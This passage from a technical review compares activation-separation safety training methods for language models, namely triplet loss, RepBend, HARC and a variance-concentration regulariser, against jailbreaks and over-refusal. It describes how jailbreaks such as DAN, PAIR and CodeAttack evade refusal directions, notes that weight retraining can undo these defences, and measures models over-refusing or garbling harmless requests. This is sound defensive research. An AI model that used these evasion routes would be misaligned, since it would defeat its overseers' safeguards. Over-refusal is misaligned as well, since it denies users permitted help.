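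| Property | Circuit breakers | RepBend | Triplet loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless activations stay close to their original values | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful activations move away from their original values | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless and harmful activations are far apart | No | No | Yes |
| Harmful activations are close to one another | No | Yes | Yes |

Keeping the harmful activations close together is meant to make the model give much the same refusal or warning to every harmful request, instead of a detailed answer. By design, this discards information about those requests. If the model mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one, it may lose the details it needs to answer.

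### What the margin does and doesn't guarantee

Each triplet term has a minimum of zero, unlike RepBend's loss. Simko and colleagues say this lets them choose the number of training steps without worrying that the distances will diverge.

That benefit depends on training reaching the margin. Until then, the harmful triplet pushes just as it would with an infinite margin. Cosine distance can't exceed 2, so almost all of the required 1,500 must come from Euclidean distance. Simko and colleagues don't report how many triplets met their margins. If few did, the margin can't explain why their models write better than RepBend's.

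The harmless triplet is also a weaker retain term than it looks, because it keeps harmless activations away from the harmful cluster without necessarily holding them in place. Suppose the harmful mean is 10 units from a harmless activation's original position, the margin is 12 and the distance is purely Euclidean. If the activation doesn't move, the loss is 0 − 10 + 12 = 2. If it drifts 50 units directly away from the harmful mean, the loss is 50 − 60 + 12, which is also 2. Drift towards the harmful mean raises the loss by 2 for every unit. Once a harmless activation meets its margin, the triplet no longer affects it, and only the KL term still protects the model's behaviour on that text.

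### Training and robustness

Simko and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 10,000 harmless samples from UltraChat and 10,000 harmful samples from two collections of jailbreaks and harmful replies. They applied the loss to layers 20 to 31.

Plain harmful requests may not produce the same activations as a successful jailbreak, a problem the designers of circuit breakers also met. A second version of the method therefore inserts a small trainable module between two layers and trains it to make the model comply with harmful requests. About 30% of the harmful activations used in training come from the model under this internal attack. This follows the common practice in contrastive learning of looking for hard triplets, because triplets that already meet the margin produce no gradient. Training this version takes up to 12 hours on one H200 GPU.

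The team also trained two reduced versions on Llama 3. One drops both terms that involve the harmful mean, leaving a loss much like the one circuit breakers use. The other drops only the term that pushes harmless activations away from the harmful mean, leaving the margin version of RepBend described in the previous section. The table gives success rates for an attack on the prompt's text and for the stronger attack on the model's input vectors. The last column is a measure of generalisation, explained below.

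| Llama 3 8B | Text attack, HarmBench judge (%) | Vector attack, HarmBench judge (%) | Vector attack, StrongREJECT judge (%) | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.3 | 100 | 90.2 | – |
| Circuit breakers | 2.9 | 90.2 | 29.3 | 0.63 |
| RepBend | 2.9 | 73.2 | 39.0 | 0.70 |
| Triplet, neither harmful-mean term | 7.1 | 92.7 | 22.0 | 0.70 |
| Triplet, no push on harmless activations | 1.4 | 78.0 | 7.3 | 0.78 |
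| Full triplet loss | 0 | 65.9 | 12.2 | 0.80 |
| Full triplet loss with internal attacks | 0 | 75.6 | 4.9 | 0.80 |

The full loss resisted both attacks better than circuit breakers and RepBend did. In a stronger text attack on 80 harmful requests, the HarmBench judge found no successes against the full loss, 11 against circuit breakers and 9 against RepBend. The vector attack covered only 41 requests, so the StrongREJECT rates of 12.2% and 29.3% correspond to 5 and 12 successes.

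It is less clear whether training with internal attacks helps. It cut the number of successful attacks from 5 to 2 according to StrongREJECT, but increased it according to the more lenient HarmBench judge. Against the stronger text attack, the model trained with internal attacks also did slightly worse, with 3 successful attacks instead of none.

The ranking of the older defences depended on which of the vector attack's six settings was used. With one setting, StrongREJECT counted 20% of attacks on RepBend as successful and 2% of those on circuit breakers. With another, the rates were 2% and 12%.

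The method worked less well on Mistral. As scored by StrongREJECT, the vector attack succeeded 34.2% of the time against the triplet model and 41.5% against circuit breakers, a difference of three requests. As scored by the HarmBench judge, it succeeded more often against the triplet model, at 97.6% compared with 85.4%. Simko and colleagues had kept the settings they used for Llama 3, and they suggest that Mistral may need its own.

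### How much does separation itself contribute?

Only the loss term that pushes on harmless activations directly separates them from harmful ones, and removing it made little difference. Without it, the vector attack succeeded on 3 of the 41 requests instead of 5, while the text attack's success rate rose from 0 to 1.4%. Simko and colleagues describe the two versions as comparable overall, which fits these numbers better than their claim that the results demonstrate the term's importance.

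Pulling the harmful activations together seems to matter more. Adding that pull to the most reduced version cut the vector attack's successes from 9 to 3. The push on harmless activations may be redundant, because if harmful activations have moved far away and harmless ones have stayed roughly where they were, the two groups are already far apart.

The generalisation measure, called the mean minimum distance ratio, tests whether training also moves activations on harmful text in unfamiliar forms. Simko and colleagues took 159 harmful requests with replies, translated them into five languages and made further copies with random capital letters. For each altered copy, they measured the distance between its activations before and after training, then divided it by the corresponding distance for the unaltered text. If training moved the original's activations by 50 units and those of a Ukrainian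 translation by 40, the ratio is 0.8. They kept the lowest ratio for each request, then averaged over requests and layers.

The ratio rose from 0.63 for circuit breakers to 0.80 for the full triplet loss. Here too, the push on harmless activations added little, raising the ratio from 0.78 to 0.80. With cosine distance, the ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.66, and the internal attacks raised it to 0.70. But the ratio counts movement in any direction, and only on harmful text. A model whose activations had all shifted by the same amount, including those on harmless text, would get a perfect ratio of 1. The ratio would be more informative if it were reported alongside how far activations moved on harmless text in the same languages and formats.

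### Effects on ability and harmless requests

Standard ability tests showed almost no damage. On Llama 3, the full triplet loss lowered the GSM8K score from 75.4% to 74.3% and raised MMLU from 63.7% to 63.9%. The score for written TruthfulQA answers, which had collapsed in the public RepBend model, fell by less than one point. The model trained with neither harmful-mean term scored within one point of the original model on GSM8K and MMLU. Mistral's scores on these two tests hardly changed.

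Simko and colleagues did not measure over-refusal or test the models on ordinary chat requests. But they warn that a model trained this way may reply incoherently if it misclassifies a harmless input as harmful, and that developers may need further safeguards before using it.

Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, measured how often this happens. They retrained the triplet method and three other defences to compare them with their own method, which pushes a model's activations on harmful prompts away from those of a different model. They ran 1,320 prompts from OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, and counted refusals and garbled replies. All figures except the MT-Bench scores are percentages.

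| Measure | Llama 3, original | Llama 3, triplet | Mistral, original | Mistral, triplet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled replies on OR-Bench | 0 | 28.4 | 0 | 33.6 |
| Refusals on OR-Bench | 66.0 | 64.8 | 22.1 | 39.7 |
| Refusals on XSTest | 3.6 | 19.2 | 8.0 | 14.4 |
| MMLU | 66.7 | 64.1 | 57.8 | 25.5 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 6.42 | 6.36 | 6.38 | 4.02 |

After training, Llama 3 coherently answered only about 7% of OR-Bench prompts, down from 34%, and Mistral answered 27%, down from 78%. These figures assume that no reply was counted as both refused and garbled. Llama 3's refusal rate alone would not have revealed the damage. Its MT-Bench score barely changed, so the model could still hold an ordinary conversation. The damage was concentrated on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, as one would expect if the model was treating them as harmful.

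In the same comparison, RepBend, whose loss has no limit, garbled only 0.1% of Llama 3's replies and 10.0% of Mistral's. This is the reverse of what Simko and colleagues found with the public Llama 3 models, and it is evidence against the idea that a margin is enough to prevent damage.

However, the retrained triplet models differ from the originals. Wertheizer and colleagues list margins of 2 and 3 instead of 500 and 1,500, and they took their harmless training data from a different source. For Llama 3, they also used ten times the published learning rate. On Mistral, the default settings in the released code garbled every reply, so they switched to the published learning rate, number of steps and loss weights. Even then, Mistral's MMLU score fell to about chance level, whereas Simko and colleagues' own Mistral model had lost nothing on that test. A gap this large suggests that the retraining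 went wrong somewhere, so the garble rates may not apply to the original models.

The small margins are one possible cause. If both teams measured distance on the same scale, then with a margin of 2 or 3 the harmless triplet would stop contributing to the loss almost as soon as the harmful cluster moved away. Only the KL term would then limit how far harmless activations could drift. A small margin limits how far training pushes harmful activations, but it also ends the protection of harmless ones sooner. Running OR-Bench on the models that Simko and colleagues released would be a much better test of whether their method has this problem.

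*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Simko co-authored, tested the released Llama 3 triplet model for resistance to tampering. Attackers could change a model's weights or internal activations, and the study counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by at most 10%. For all 21 models, including the triplet one, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 out of 1. The separation may therefore protect a model from hostile prompts without protecting it from someone who can retrain it.

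### Later variants

*Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (2026) applies a triplet loss with a margin to the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. It orders the activations from unsafe reasoning, through reasoning in which the model reconsiders, to safe reasoning. A further term ties positions along this path to a probability of being safe that changes gradually from one end to the other. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to produce safer reasoning. A graded order could represent doubtful cases as intermediate, whereas the two-group methods have to assign them to one group or the other.

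*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) avoids the risk of distorting the chat model by training a separate sentence encoder, a network that turns a whole text into one vector. The loss compares pairs of texts and falls as pairs from the same group become more similar than pairs from different groups. It has no margin, but its gradient shrinks as the gap in similarity grows. Because the encoder serves only as a detector, it can wrongly block harmless requests but can't damage the chat model's ability to answer those it lets through.

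## HARC: separating along two directions and leaving the rest alone

A developer can also try to limit distortion by training the chat model itself but acting on only a few of the thousands of directions in its activations. HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), which Chua and colleagues published in July 2026, trains the model so that harmful requests activate both the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction, while harmless requests activate neither. The researchers say that this "leaves the rest of the residual stream intact". The trained models do largely keep their abilities, but the experiments suggest that this is due more to the retain term than to targeting only two directions.

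### Why both directions, and why in the reply too

Chua and colleagues first examined how three jailbreaks get past the safety training of Llama-3.1-8B. DAN asks the model to play a character without rules, PAIR uses another language model to reword the request, and CodeAttack hides the request in a programming task. At layer 27, successful DAN prompts activated the harmfulness direction but not the refusal direction. Successful PAIR prompts did the opposite, and successful CodeAttack prompts activated neither, much like harmless prompts. The PAIR result complicates the case for HARC, because the model gave harmful answers even though those prompts activated the refusal direction.

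Once the model began to reply, its activations under DAN and PAIR clustered with those for ordinary harmful replies, and its activations under CodeAttack moved partway toward them. So the activations often represented the text as harmful while the model was writing it, even if they hadn't represented the request that way. HARC therefore adds a second pair of directions, computed from the average activation over the first 32 tokens of a reply. The reply-side harmfulness direction is the mean for harmful replies minus the mean for harmless ones, and the reply-side refusal direction is the mean for refusals minus the mean for harmful replies.

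The method assumes that a model can still recognise harm when its refusal fails. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) supports this for models weakened by fine-tuning, though not for jailbreaks.

### The losses

Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine similarity between the activation at the last token of the request and the harmfulness direction. Let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the similarity between the activation at the end of the template and the refusal direction. With a margin of $m = 0.5$, the penalties on a harmful and a harmless prompt are

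$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}}),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, p_{\text{ref}}).$$

Each term is a hinge, a function that is flat at zero up to a point and then rises in a straight line. Replies get the same penalties with the reply-side directions. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prompt}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reply}} + 10\,\mathrm{KL} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}.$$

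The KL term is a retain term on harmless replies, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}$ is cross-entropy on written refusals to harmful prompts.

These targets are much milder than the Ref-Teacher's +1 and −1. In the toy example from the first section, all three harmful prompts have similarities above 0.9, so HARC's penalty on them is zero. The harmless prompts, at 0.80, 0.14 and −0.60, add 0.94. The Ref-Teacher's penalty on the same six prompts totals 3.48. It keeps pushing the prompt at −0.60 towards −1, while HARC's penalty has no effect on that prompt.

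When an activation has a similarity of 0.5 to one direction, 75% of its squared length is left for other content. In the Llama and Gemma versions of the Ref-Teacher, that share fell below 6% for nearly all harmful prompts. On the reply side, a single averaged activation has to reach a similarity of 0.5 to each of two directions, which leaves half of its squared length for other content if the directions are at right angles. Harmless activations, whose details matter most for a useful answer, need no component along either direction.

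No term in the loss ties harmfulness to refusal, despite the method's name. Each hinge is separate, so a model could satisfy all of them on the training prompts and still fail to refuse when a new jailbreak suppresses only the refusal direction. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the coupling arises indirectly, over many updates. The harmful training prompts are also paired with refusals. If the reply-side hinge is computed on those refusals, training never acts on a harmful reply in progress, the situation that motivated it.

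### Choosing the layers and updating the directions

HARC applies the hinges only at a few layers. It scores each layer by

$$\text{score} = \big(1 - |c_{\text{prompt}}|\big)\big(1 - |c_{\text{reply}}|\big)\,|c_{\text{harm}}|\,|c_{\text{ref}}|.$$

Here $c_{\text{prompt}}$ is the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions on the prompt side, and $c_{\text{reply}}$ is the same for the reply side. $c_{\text{harm}}$ is the cosine similarity between the two harmfulness directions, and $c_{\text{ref}}$ is the same for the two refusal directions. A layer scores highly if its harmfulness and refusal directions are distinct and each is similar in the prompt and the reply.

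At layer 12 of Qwen-2.5-7B, $c_{\text{reply}}$ is 0.42, $c_{\text{harm}}$ is 0.19 and $c_{\text{ref}}$ is 0.10. Assuming $c_{\text{prompt}}$ is 0.1, the score is about 0.010. At layer 27, the values are 0.69, 0.31 and 0.30, and the score is about 0.026. Layer 27 scores higher because its prompt and reply directions match better, even though its two reply-side directions are less distinct.

HARC cannot choose layer 27 of Qwen, because the rule excludes layers near either end of the network. It chose layers 25 to 28 in Llama and 21 to 24 in Qwen, the last four that the rule allows in each model, so the cut-off may have determined the choice as much as the score did. Training starts with two layers and increases to four over the first 1,000 of its 4,000 steps, so that the earliest updates disturb the network less.

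Like the Ref-Teacher, HARC recomputes its directions during training. Every 200 steps, it blends the new directions with the old ones:

$$v \leftarrow \mathrm{normalise}\big(0.7\,v_{\text{old}} + 0.3\,v_{\text{new}}\big).$$

After 1,000 steps, the original direction makes up about $0.7^5$, or 17%, of the blend. This moving average reduces the noise from any one estimate, whereas the Ref-Teacher replaces its direction entirely.

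*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* provides evidence that updating matters. It trained models that lacked a refusal mechanism, using a harmfulness probe as the training signal and a KL term to preserve their other behaviour. With a frozen probe, the activations crossed the probe's boundary but the replies stayed mostly harmful. Retraining the probe during training reduced harmful replies substantially, with a modest loss of usefulness. HARC depends less on its directions because it also trains on written refusals, and Chua and colleagues did not compare updated directions with fixed ones.

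### How the activations moved

After training, the harmfulness and refusal directions were much more similar in the trained layers of both models. In Llama, the similarity peaked at layer 27 and stayed high in layers 29 to 31, which receive the trained layers' output. DAN and PAIR prompts moved into the harmful cluster. Harmful, DAN and PAIR replies collapsed into a single narrow band, while harmless replies stayed well apart from them.

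Earlier layers showed little change in the angle between the two directions. Chua and colleagues attribute this to gradients not flowing back through positions that the loss doesn't penalise. But a layer-27 activation depends on every layer before it, so the gradient does reach the adapters in earlier layers. The activations in those layers may have changed without changing that angle.

CodeAttack prompts remained among the harmless ones. A likely reason is that the training data contained few or no requests disguised as code. What the model learned from plain requests would then carry over only to prompts in which it already detects some harm. The researchers instead argue that the loss can only amplify a signal that already exists, because its gradient grows with the activation's component along each direction. That is wrong for cosine similarity, whose gradient is largest when the activation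 is at right angles to the direction, so a code-disguised request in the training data would have produced a strong gradient.

Chua and colleagues suggest including requests disguised as code in the data used to compute the directions. Adding these requests to the training prompts would address the problem more directly.

### Results on four models

The group trained LoRA adapters on harmful prompts from the circuit-breaker dataset and harmless conversations from UltraChat. Plain fine-tuning used the same data but only a cross-entropy loss on the replies. Attack success is the average over PAIR, CodeAttack, DeepInception (nested fictional scenes) and PAP (persuasive rewording). The ability column is the average over MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval, IFEval and MT-Bench. All figures are percentages.

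| Model | Training | Attack success | XSTest refusals | CoCoNot refusals | IFEval | Average ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 43.0 | 10.9 | 7.4 | 52.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Plain fine-tuning | 15.7 | 23.9 | 27.5 | 45.7 | 64.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC | 9.2 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 51.2 | 67.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None | 63.2 | 9.1 | 9.4 | 53.6 | 71.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Plain fine-tuning | 25.7 | 33.9 | 40.9 | 33.1 | 63.0 |
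| Qwen-2.5-7B | HARC | 13.3 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 51.0 | 71.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 61.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 59.6 | 79.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | HARC | 6.4 | 6.5 | 7.4 | 64.7 | 79.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | None | 52.3 | 0.4 | 2.7 | 67.6 | 79.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | HARC | 14.8 | 3.5 | 14.8 | 64.0 | 78.5 |

On the two smaller models, HARC cut attack success by more than three-quarters and made the models refuse fewer XSTest prompts than before. RepBend lowered attack success further, but the models trained with it refused nearly everything. This may be partly because the group's re-implementation squares the distances, which makes the unlimited push grow as activations move away. HARC gave similar results across three random seeds, while each rival method had only one run.

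Qwen-2.5-7B's ability average rose only because the model solved about seven more of HumanEval's 164 programming problems, while its average over the other four tests fell from 73.3 to 72.6. MMLU and GSM8K used just 250 questions each, so they could easily miss a loss of two or three points.

Over-refusal rose on both large models. Qwen-2.5-72B refused 14.8% of CoCoNot prompts after training, more than five times its original rate, and Llama-3.1-70B's rate nearly quadrupled. Chua and colleagues call these results "close to baseline", which is fair for XSTest on Llama but not for CoCoNot. The large models started with very low refusal rates, so they had less room to improve. Settings chosen for smaller models may also be too strong for larger ones.

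After HARC training, CodeAttack was the most successful of the four attacks on every model, although it had not been the most successful on any of them before. HARC lowered its success rate only from 35.0% to 29.0% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 41.7% to 34.0% on Qwen-2.5-7B, but plain fine-tuning raised it on both. On Llama-3.1-70B, HARC lowered it much more, from 68.8% to 24.2%.

Adding DPO, which trains a model to prefer the safer of two replies, reduced attack success to 1.5% on Llama-3.1-8B but raised CoCoNot refusals to 19.5%. On Qwen-2.5-7B it nearly doubled attack success, to 26.0%, so later training can undo part of HARC's benefit even when that training is meant to improve safety.

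According to the appendix, the attack figures are averages of a judge's scores from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, rather than shares of successful attacks. An average score of 1.37, for example, gives 9.2%. But for each attack on the two smaller models, HARC's figure is a whole percentage, while many of the other methods' figures are not. The group may have rounded HARC's results, or it may have counted successes among the 100 prompts for HARC and averaged scores for the other methods, in which case the rows are not strictly comparable. The figures for the large models don't show this pattern, and the drop in attack success there is just as large.

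### What each part of the loss contributes

An ablation added the terms one by one. Attack success here covers three attacks, without DeepInception.

| Terms in the loss | Llama-3.1-8B, attack success (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest refusals (%) | Qwen-2.5-7B, attack success (%) | Qwen-2.5-7B, XSTest refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 18.0 | 23.9 | 31.2 | 33.9 |
| Cross-entropy and KL | 23.3 | 6.5 | 40.0 | 9.6 |
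| The same, with prompt hinges | 12.0 | 3.9 | 14.7 | 5.7 |
| The same, with reply hinges | 11.3 | 7.8 | 21.7 | 10.4 |
| All terms (HARC) | 12.0 | 3.5 | 17.3 | 2.6 |

The KL term accounts for most of the fall in over-refusal. On Llama, XSTest refusals were 20.4 points lower with full HARC than with plain fine-tuning, and 17.4 of those points came from adding the KL term, before any hinge term. On Qwen, the KL term accounted for 24.3 of 31.3 points. It also restored most of the ability lost in plain fine-tuning. On Qwen, the average over four ability tests fell from 73.3 to 63.9 with cross-entropy alone, and recovered to 72.7 with the KL term added.

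The hinges mainly improve robustness. Chua and colleagues say that the KL term left robustness "essentially unchanged", but attack success rose by 5 points on Llama and 9 on Qwen. Adding the hinges then roughly halved attack success on both models without bringing back the over-refusal. This is the paper's best evidence that separation improves behaviour, and a bounded target probably helped limit the side effects.

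The evidence for using both positions is weaker. On average, full HARC resisted attacks no better than the version with only prompt hinges, and on Qwen it did slightly worse. It was also weaker against CodeAttack than either single-position version on both models, although the reply hinges were meant to catch attacks that leave no trace in the prompt. Full HARC did refuse the fewest XSTest prompts, about one fewer than the prompt-only version on Llama and about eight fewer on Qwen.

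Every test switched a term fully on or off, and none varied the margin or the strength of the KL term. The results therefore can't show how far HARC could push activations apart before causing damage, or whether targets of +1 and −1 would have done worse with the same KL term.

### Does the rest of the activation stay intact?

Chua and colleagues measured the angles between the directions, projections onto them, and the models' behaviour. Their claim is about how far activations on harmless text moved outside the harmfulness–refusal plane, but they did not report this. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) found that safety fine-tuning can shift the principal axes of the activations. The same analysis would show whether HARC avoids this, and other researchers could run it because Chua and colleagues have released the adapters.

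Training can be expected to cause some change outside the plane, because cosine similarity depends on the whole activation and can be raised by shrinking the parts that lie outside the direction. For the toy activation (1, 0), the gradient was (0, 0.6), which has a component of 0.36 along $\hat{r}$ and 0.48 at right angles to it. In general, if the cosine similarity is $c$, a fraction $c^2$ of the squared gradient lies outside the direction. HARC's margin keeps this fraction below a quarter for harmful prompts, because the loss stops raising the similarity once it reaches 0.5. The gradient of a loss based on projection would lie entirely along the direction.

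The weight changes aren't confined to the trained layers either. The published total of 84 million trainable parameters matches rank-32 adapters on the attention and MLP matrices of all 32 Llama layers. The hinge terms can change any layer up to the ones where they are computed, and the cross-entropy and KL terms can change every layer. The hinges measure activations only along the two directions, but this doesn't limit what training can change.

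Even a change within the plane could affect other content in later layers. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found a refusal direction at right angles to the usual difference-of-means direction. When they removed it from the activations, the usual direction also became weaker in later layers, and removing the usual direction likewise weakened the new one. Directions at right angles can still interact because attention and MLPs are not linear.

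The same researchers removed the usual refusal direction from seven models, and TruthfulQA scores fell by 3 to 8 points in every one. HARC's harmless hinge is a milder version of this, since it trains away any positive projection of harmless prompts onto that direction. Chua and colleagues didn't run TruthfulQA. Tests of moral reasoning would also be useful, because *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that in OLMo-3 the harmfulness direction overlaps moderately with the directions that represent moral concepts. The overlap is much smaller in GPT-OSS.

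Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) object more broadly in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They took the largest directions in the weight change that turns a base model into a safety-trained one. Fine-tuning updates restricted to these directions had more effect than updates restricted to random ones, whether the data taught mathematics or harmful replies. When they removed these directions from an update trained on a mixture of both, mathematical ability fell faster than when they removed random ones, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate. They conclude that safety and general learning share directions.

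This doesn't refute HARC, which selects directions in activations rather than weights. Ponkshe and colleagues also report that harmful and harmless prompts activate overlapping regions, but two groups can spread along the same main axes and still be separable along one direction. But their result suggests that HARC's adapters may have to use weight directions that matter for other skills, and only the KL term discourages damage to those skills.

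Developers could limit the weights themselves more strictly. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) estimates which weight changes would affect general tasks such as reasoning and coding, and removes those changes from each safety update. The protection is exact only for very small updates. Stricter limits may also reduce safety somewhat. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) started training inside a subspace associated with safety. Adding a penalty for leaving that subspace worsened the safety score slightly, from 1.17 to 1.24 (lower is safer).

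Chua and colleagues found that someone who can retrain the weights can easily undo HARC's narrow change. This fits *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026), which found that refusal is easier to remove when it is concentrated in few dimensions. Chua and colleagues also did not test prompts designed specifically to defeat HARC. Wollschläger and colleagues found that refusal spans up to five dimensions in every model they tested, so HARC strengthens only part of what makes a model refuse.

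## When repetitive safety data narrows the representation

Ordinary safety fine-tuning may distort a model's representation even without a separation penalty, because the refusals it trains on are so similar. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper from Baidu and Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, traces over-refusal to this repetition and proposes a loss term on activations as a fix.

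### Varied requests, similar replies

The researchers took about 100,000 replies from each of three safety datasets and compared them with 100,000 ordinary replies from Tülu 3, an open collection of instruction data. They left out the prompts because fine-tuning computes its loss only on the replies.

One of their measures is token entropy, $H_1 = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is token $i$'s share of the text. A text made up of four equally common tokens has an entropy of 2 bits. If one of the tokens makes up 85% of the text and the others 5% each, the entropy falls to 0.85 bits. Another measure, two-word diversity, is the number of distinct two-word sequences divided by the total number of two-word sequences.

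| Replies from | Token entropy | Two-word diversity |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 9.18 | 0.048 |
| Tülu 3, safety part | 10.05 | 0.103 |
| WildGuardMix | 11.11 | 0.152 |
| Tülu 3, ordinary part | 12.05 | 0.205 |

If these entropies are in bits, WildJailbreak's replies are about as varied as text drawn evenly from 580 tokens, compared with 4,200 for the ordinary replies. The averages over the three safety datasets are about 10.1 and 0.10, so safety replies are more repetitive than ordinary ones, but by less than the abstract suggests. The abstract gives WildJailbreak's figures as if they described safety data in general.

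When almost every harmful request in the training data gets the same kind of reply, a model can lower its loss without representing what each request is about. It only has to detect a cue for refusal, which may be just an alarming word. A Llama-3.2-1B model fine-tuned on Tülu 3 apologised and declined to help when asked "How can I smash my exam next week?"

### Variance concentration

Variance concentration is the share of the total variance in a set of activations that lies along the top few principal axes. If $\sigma_j$ are the singular values of the matrix of activations, after subtracting their mean, the share along the top $k$ axes is

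$$C_k = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sigma_j^2}{\sum_{j}\sigma_j^2}.$$

Suppose four prompts have the activations (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2). The squared values add up to 8 on each axis, so $C_1$ is 50%. If fine-tuning moves the activations to (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the sums become 18 and 2, and $C_1$ rises to 90%. The last two prompts are now 2 units apart instead of 4, so later layers have a smaller difference to distinguish them by. A strong cosine penalty shrinks the spread along other directions by design, but here the repetitive data would cause it.

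A high share doesn't prove that anything has shrunk. The activations (6, 0), (−6, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2) also give 90%, but the last two are still 4 units apart.

Chen and colleagues applied the same formula, without subtracting the mean, to gradients from 200 harmless prompts. They paired each prompt with a helpful reply and then with a refusal, so only the replies differed. The top ten directions held 29% of the squared gradient with helpful replies and 57% with refusals. Subtracting the average gradient first reduced these figures to 24% and 32%, so most of the increase came from a component that all the refusals' gradients shared. Pairing the same refusals with harmful prompts gave 78%, or 59% after subtracting the average, so repetition in the replies explains only part of the concentration.

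In a small OLMo-2 model, Labunets found that repeated refusal openings are also associated with activation changes that occupy few dimensions. More varied openings can spread these changes over more dimensions. Both results support the idea that stock refusals narrow the changes made by training, but neither shows that this narrowing causes over-refusal.

### FlowLens

To study the effect on activations, *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* introduces FlowLens, which analyses all of a model's layers together:

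1. Run each prompt through the model, without a chat template or final punctuation, and record the last token's activation at every layer.
2. Stack the activations from all prompts and layers as the rows of one matrix, and subtract the average row.
3. Find the principal axes of this matrix and keep the top three. The researchers chose three because an estimate based on distances between neighbouring points put the data's intrinsic dimension at 2.98.
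4. To compare two models, take the third axis of each and compute the absolute cosine similarity between them. A value of 1 means the axis has not turned.

Within the same model, activations trace a smooth curve from the first layer to the last on ordinary prompts, but the curve fluctuates irregularly on safety prompts.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on mixtures with different shares of safety data. They compared each model's third axis with that of the model trained without safety data, and measured over-refusal on XSTest. The table shows six of their eleven mixtures.

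| Safety data (%) | Similarity of the third axis | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 63 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 79 |
| 40 | 0.85 | 84 |
| 60 | 0.84 | 82 |
| 80 | 0.77 | 85 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 97 |

These similarities measure how far an axis turned, not how much variance it holds. The researchers write that variance along the axis also grew steadily, but they give no figures, so the evidence for the narrowing is weaker than the evidence for the turning.

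Across all eleven mixtures, the correlation between similarity and over-refusal is about −0.94. But similarity and over-refusal both depend on the share of safety data, so they would be correlated even if the axis were unrelated to refusal. A separate comparison suggests that safety data turn the axis more than other data do. A model trained only on safety data had a similarity of 0.84 to a shared reference axis, while models trained on general data stayed above 0.98.

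In the table, the model trained without safety data refused 63% of harmless prompts, which is surprisingly high. The model trained on the 10% mixture refused 74%, but in a later experiment, a model trained on the full Tülu 3 mixture, which is about 11% safety examples, refused only about 49% of XSTest's harmless prompts. The upward trend in over-refusal is more believable than the individual rates.

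FlowLens also gives most of its weight to late layers. The average activation in Llama-3.2-1B grows from a length of about 9 in the first layer to about 940 in the last, and variance grows with the square of length. A distortion confined to early or middle layers could barely affect the principal axes.

The researchers chose this method over cosine similarity because cosine similarity is sensitive to punctuation. Across 450 XSTest questions that ended in question marks, the average similarity between prompts fell from 1.0 in the first layer to 0.6 in the last. Without the question marks, it rose from 0 to 0.6. An early activation probably encodes little more than its own token, so prompts that all end in "?" have nearly identical final-token activations in the first layer. Projections onto the first FlowLens axis with and without the question marks had a correlation above 0.98 at every layer.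 Methods such as the Ref-Teacher, which measure cosine similarity at the last token of a request, may therefore need consistent formatting, especially if they use early layers.

### A regulariser against over-refusal

The researchers first considered a loss that would make safety and ordinary examples share the same principal axes. That would require enough of both kinds in every batch, so they chose a simpler term, the variance concentration loss (VCL):

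$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{VCL}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{VCL}} = -\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sigma_j^2}{\sum_{j}\sigma_j^2}.$$

They compute it on activations from layers between 30% and 50% of the way through the network, which worked best of the three windows tested. The best weight was $\gamma = 50$, out of 0.5, 5, 50 and 100.

*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* says in its abstract that VCL "penalizes excessive variance concentration", but the formula rewards concentration. In the toy example, raising the variance share from 50% to 90% lowers $\mathcal{L}_{\text{VCL}}$ from −0.5 to −0.9, so training would favour the change. The researchers also write, when introducing the formula, that it encourages variance to concentrate along a few directions. They may want one stable set of main axes for all kinds of text,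 so that repetitive refusals can't turn them. In that case, the problem would be unstable axes, and a narrower representation would be part of the solution. The paper gives no variance shares before and after VCL training, so it's unclear which way the representation moved. Training one model with each sign of the term would settle the question.

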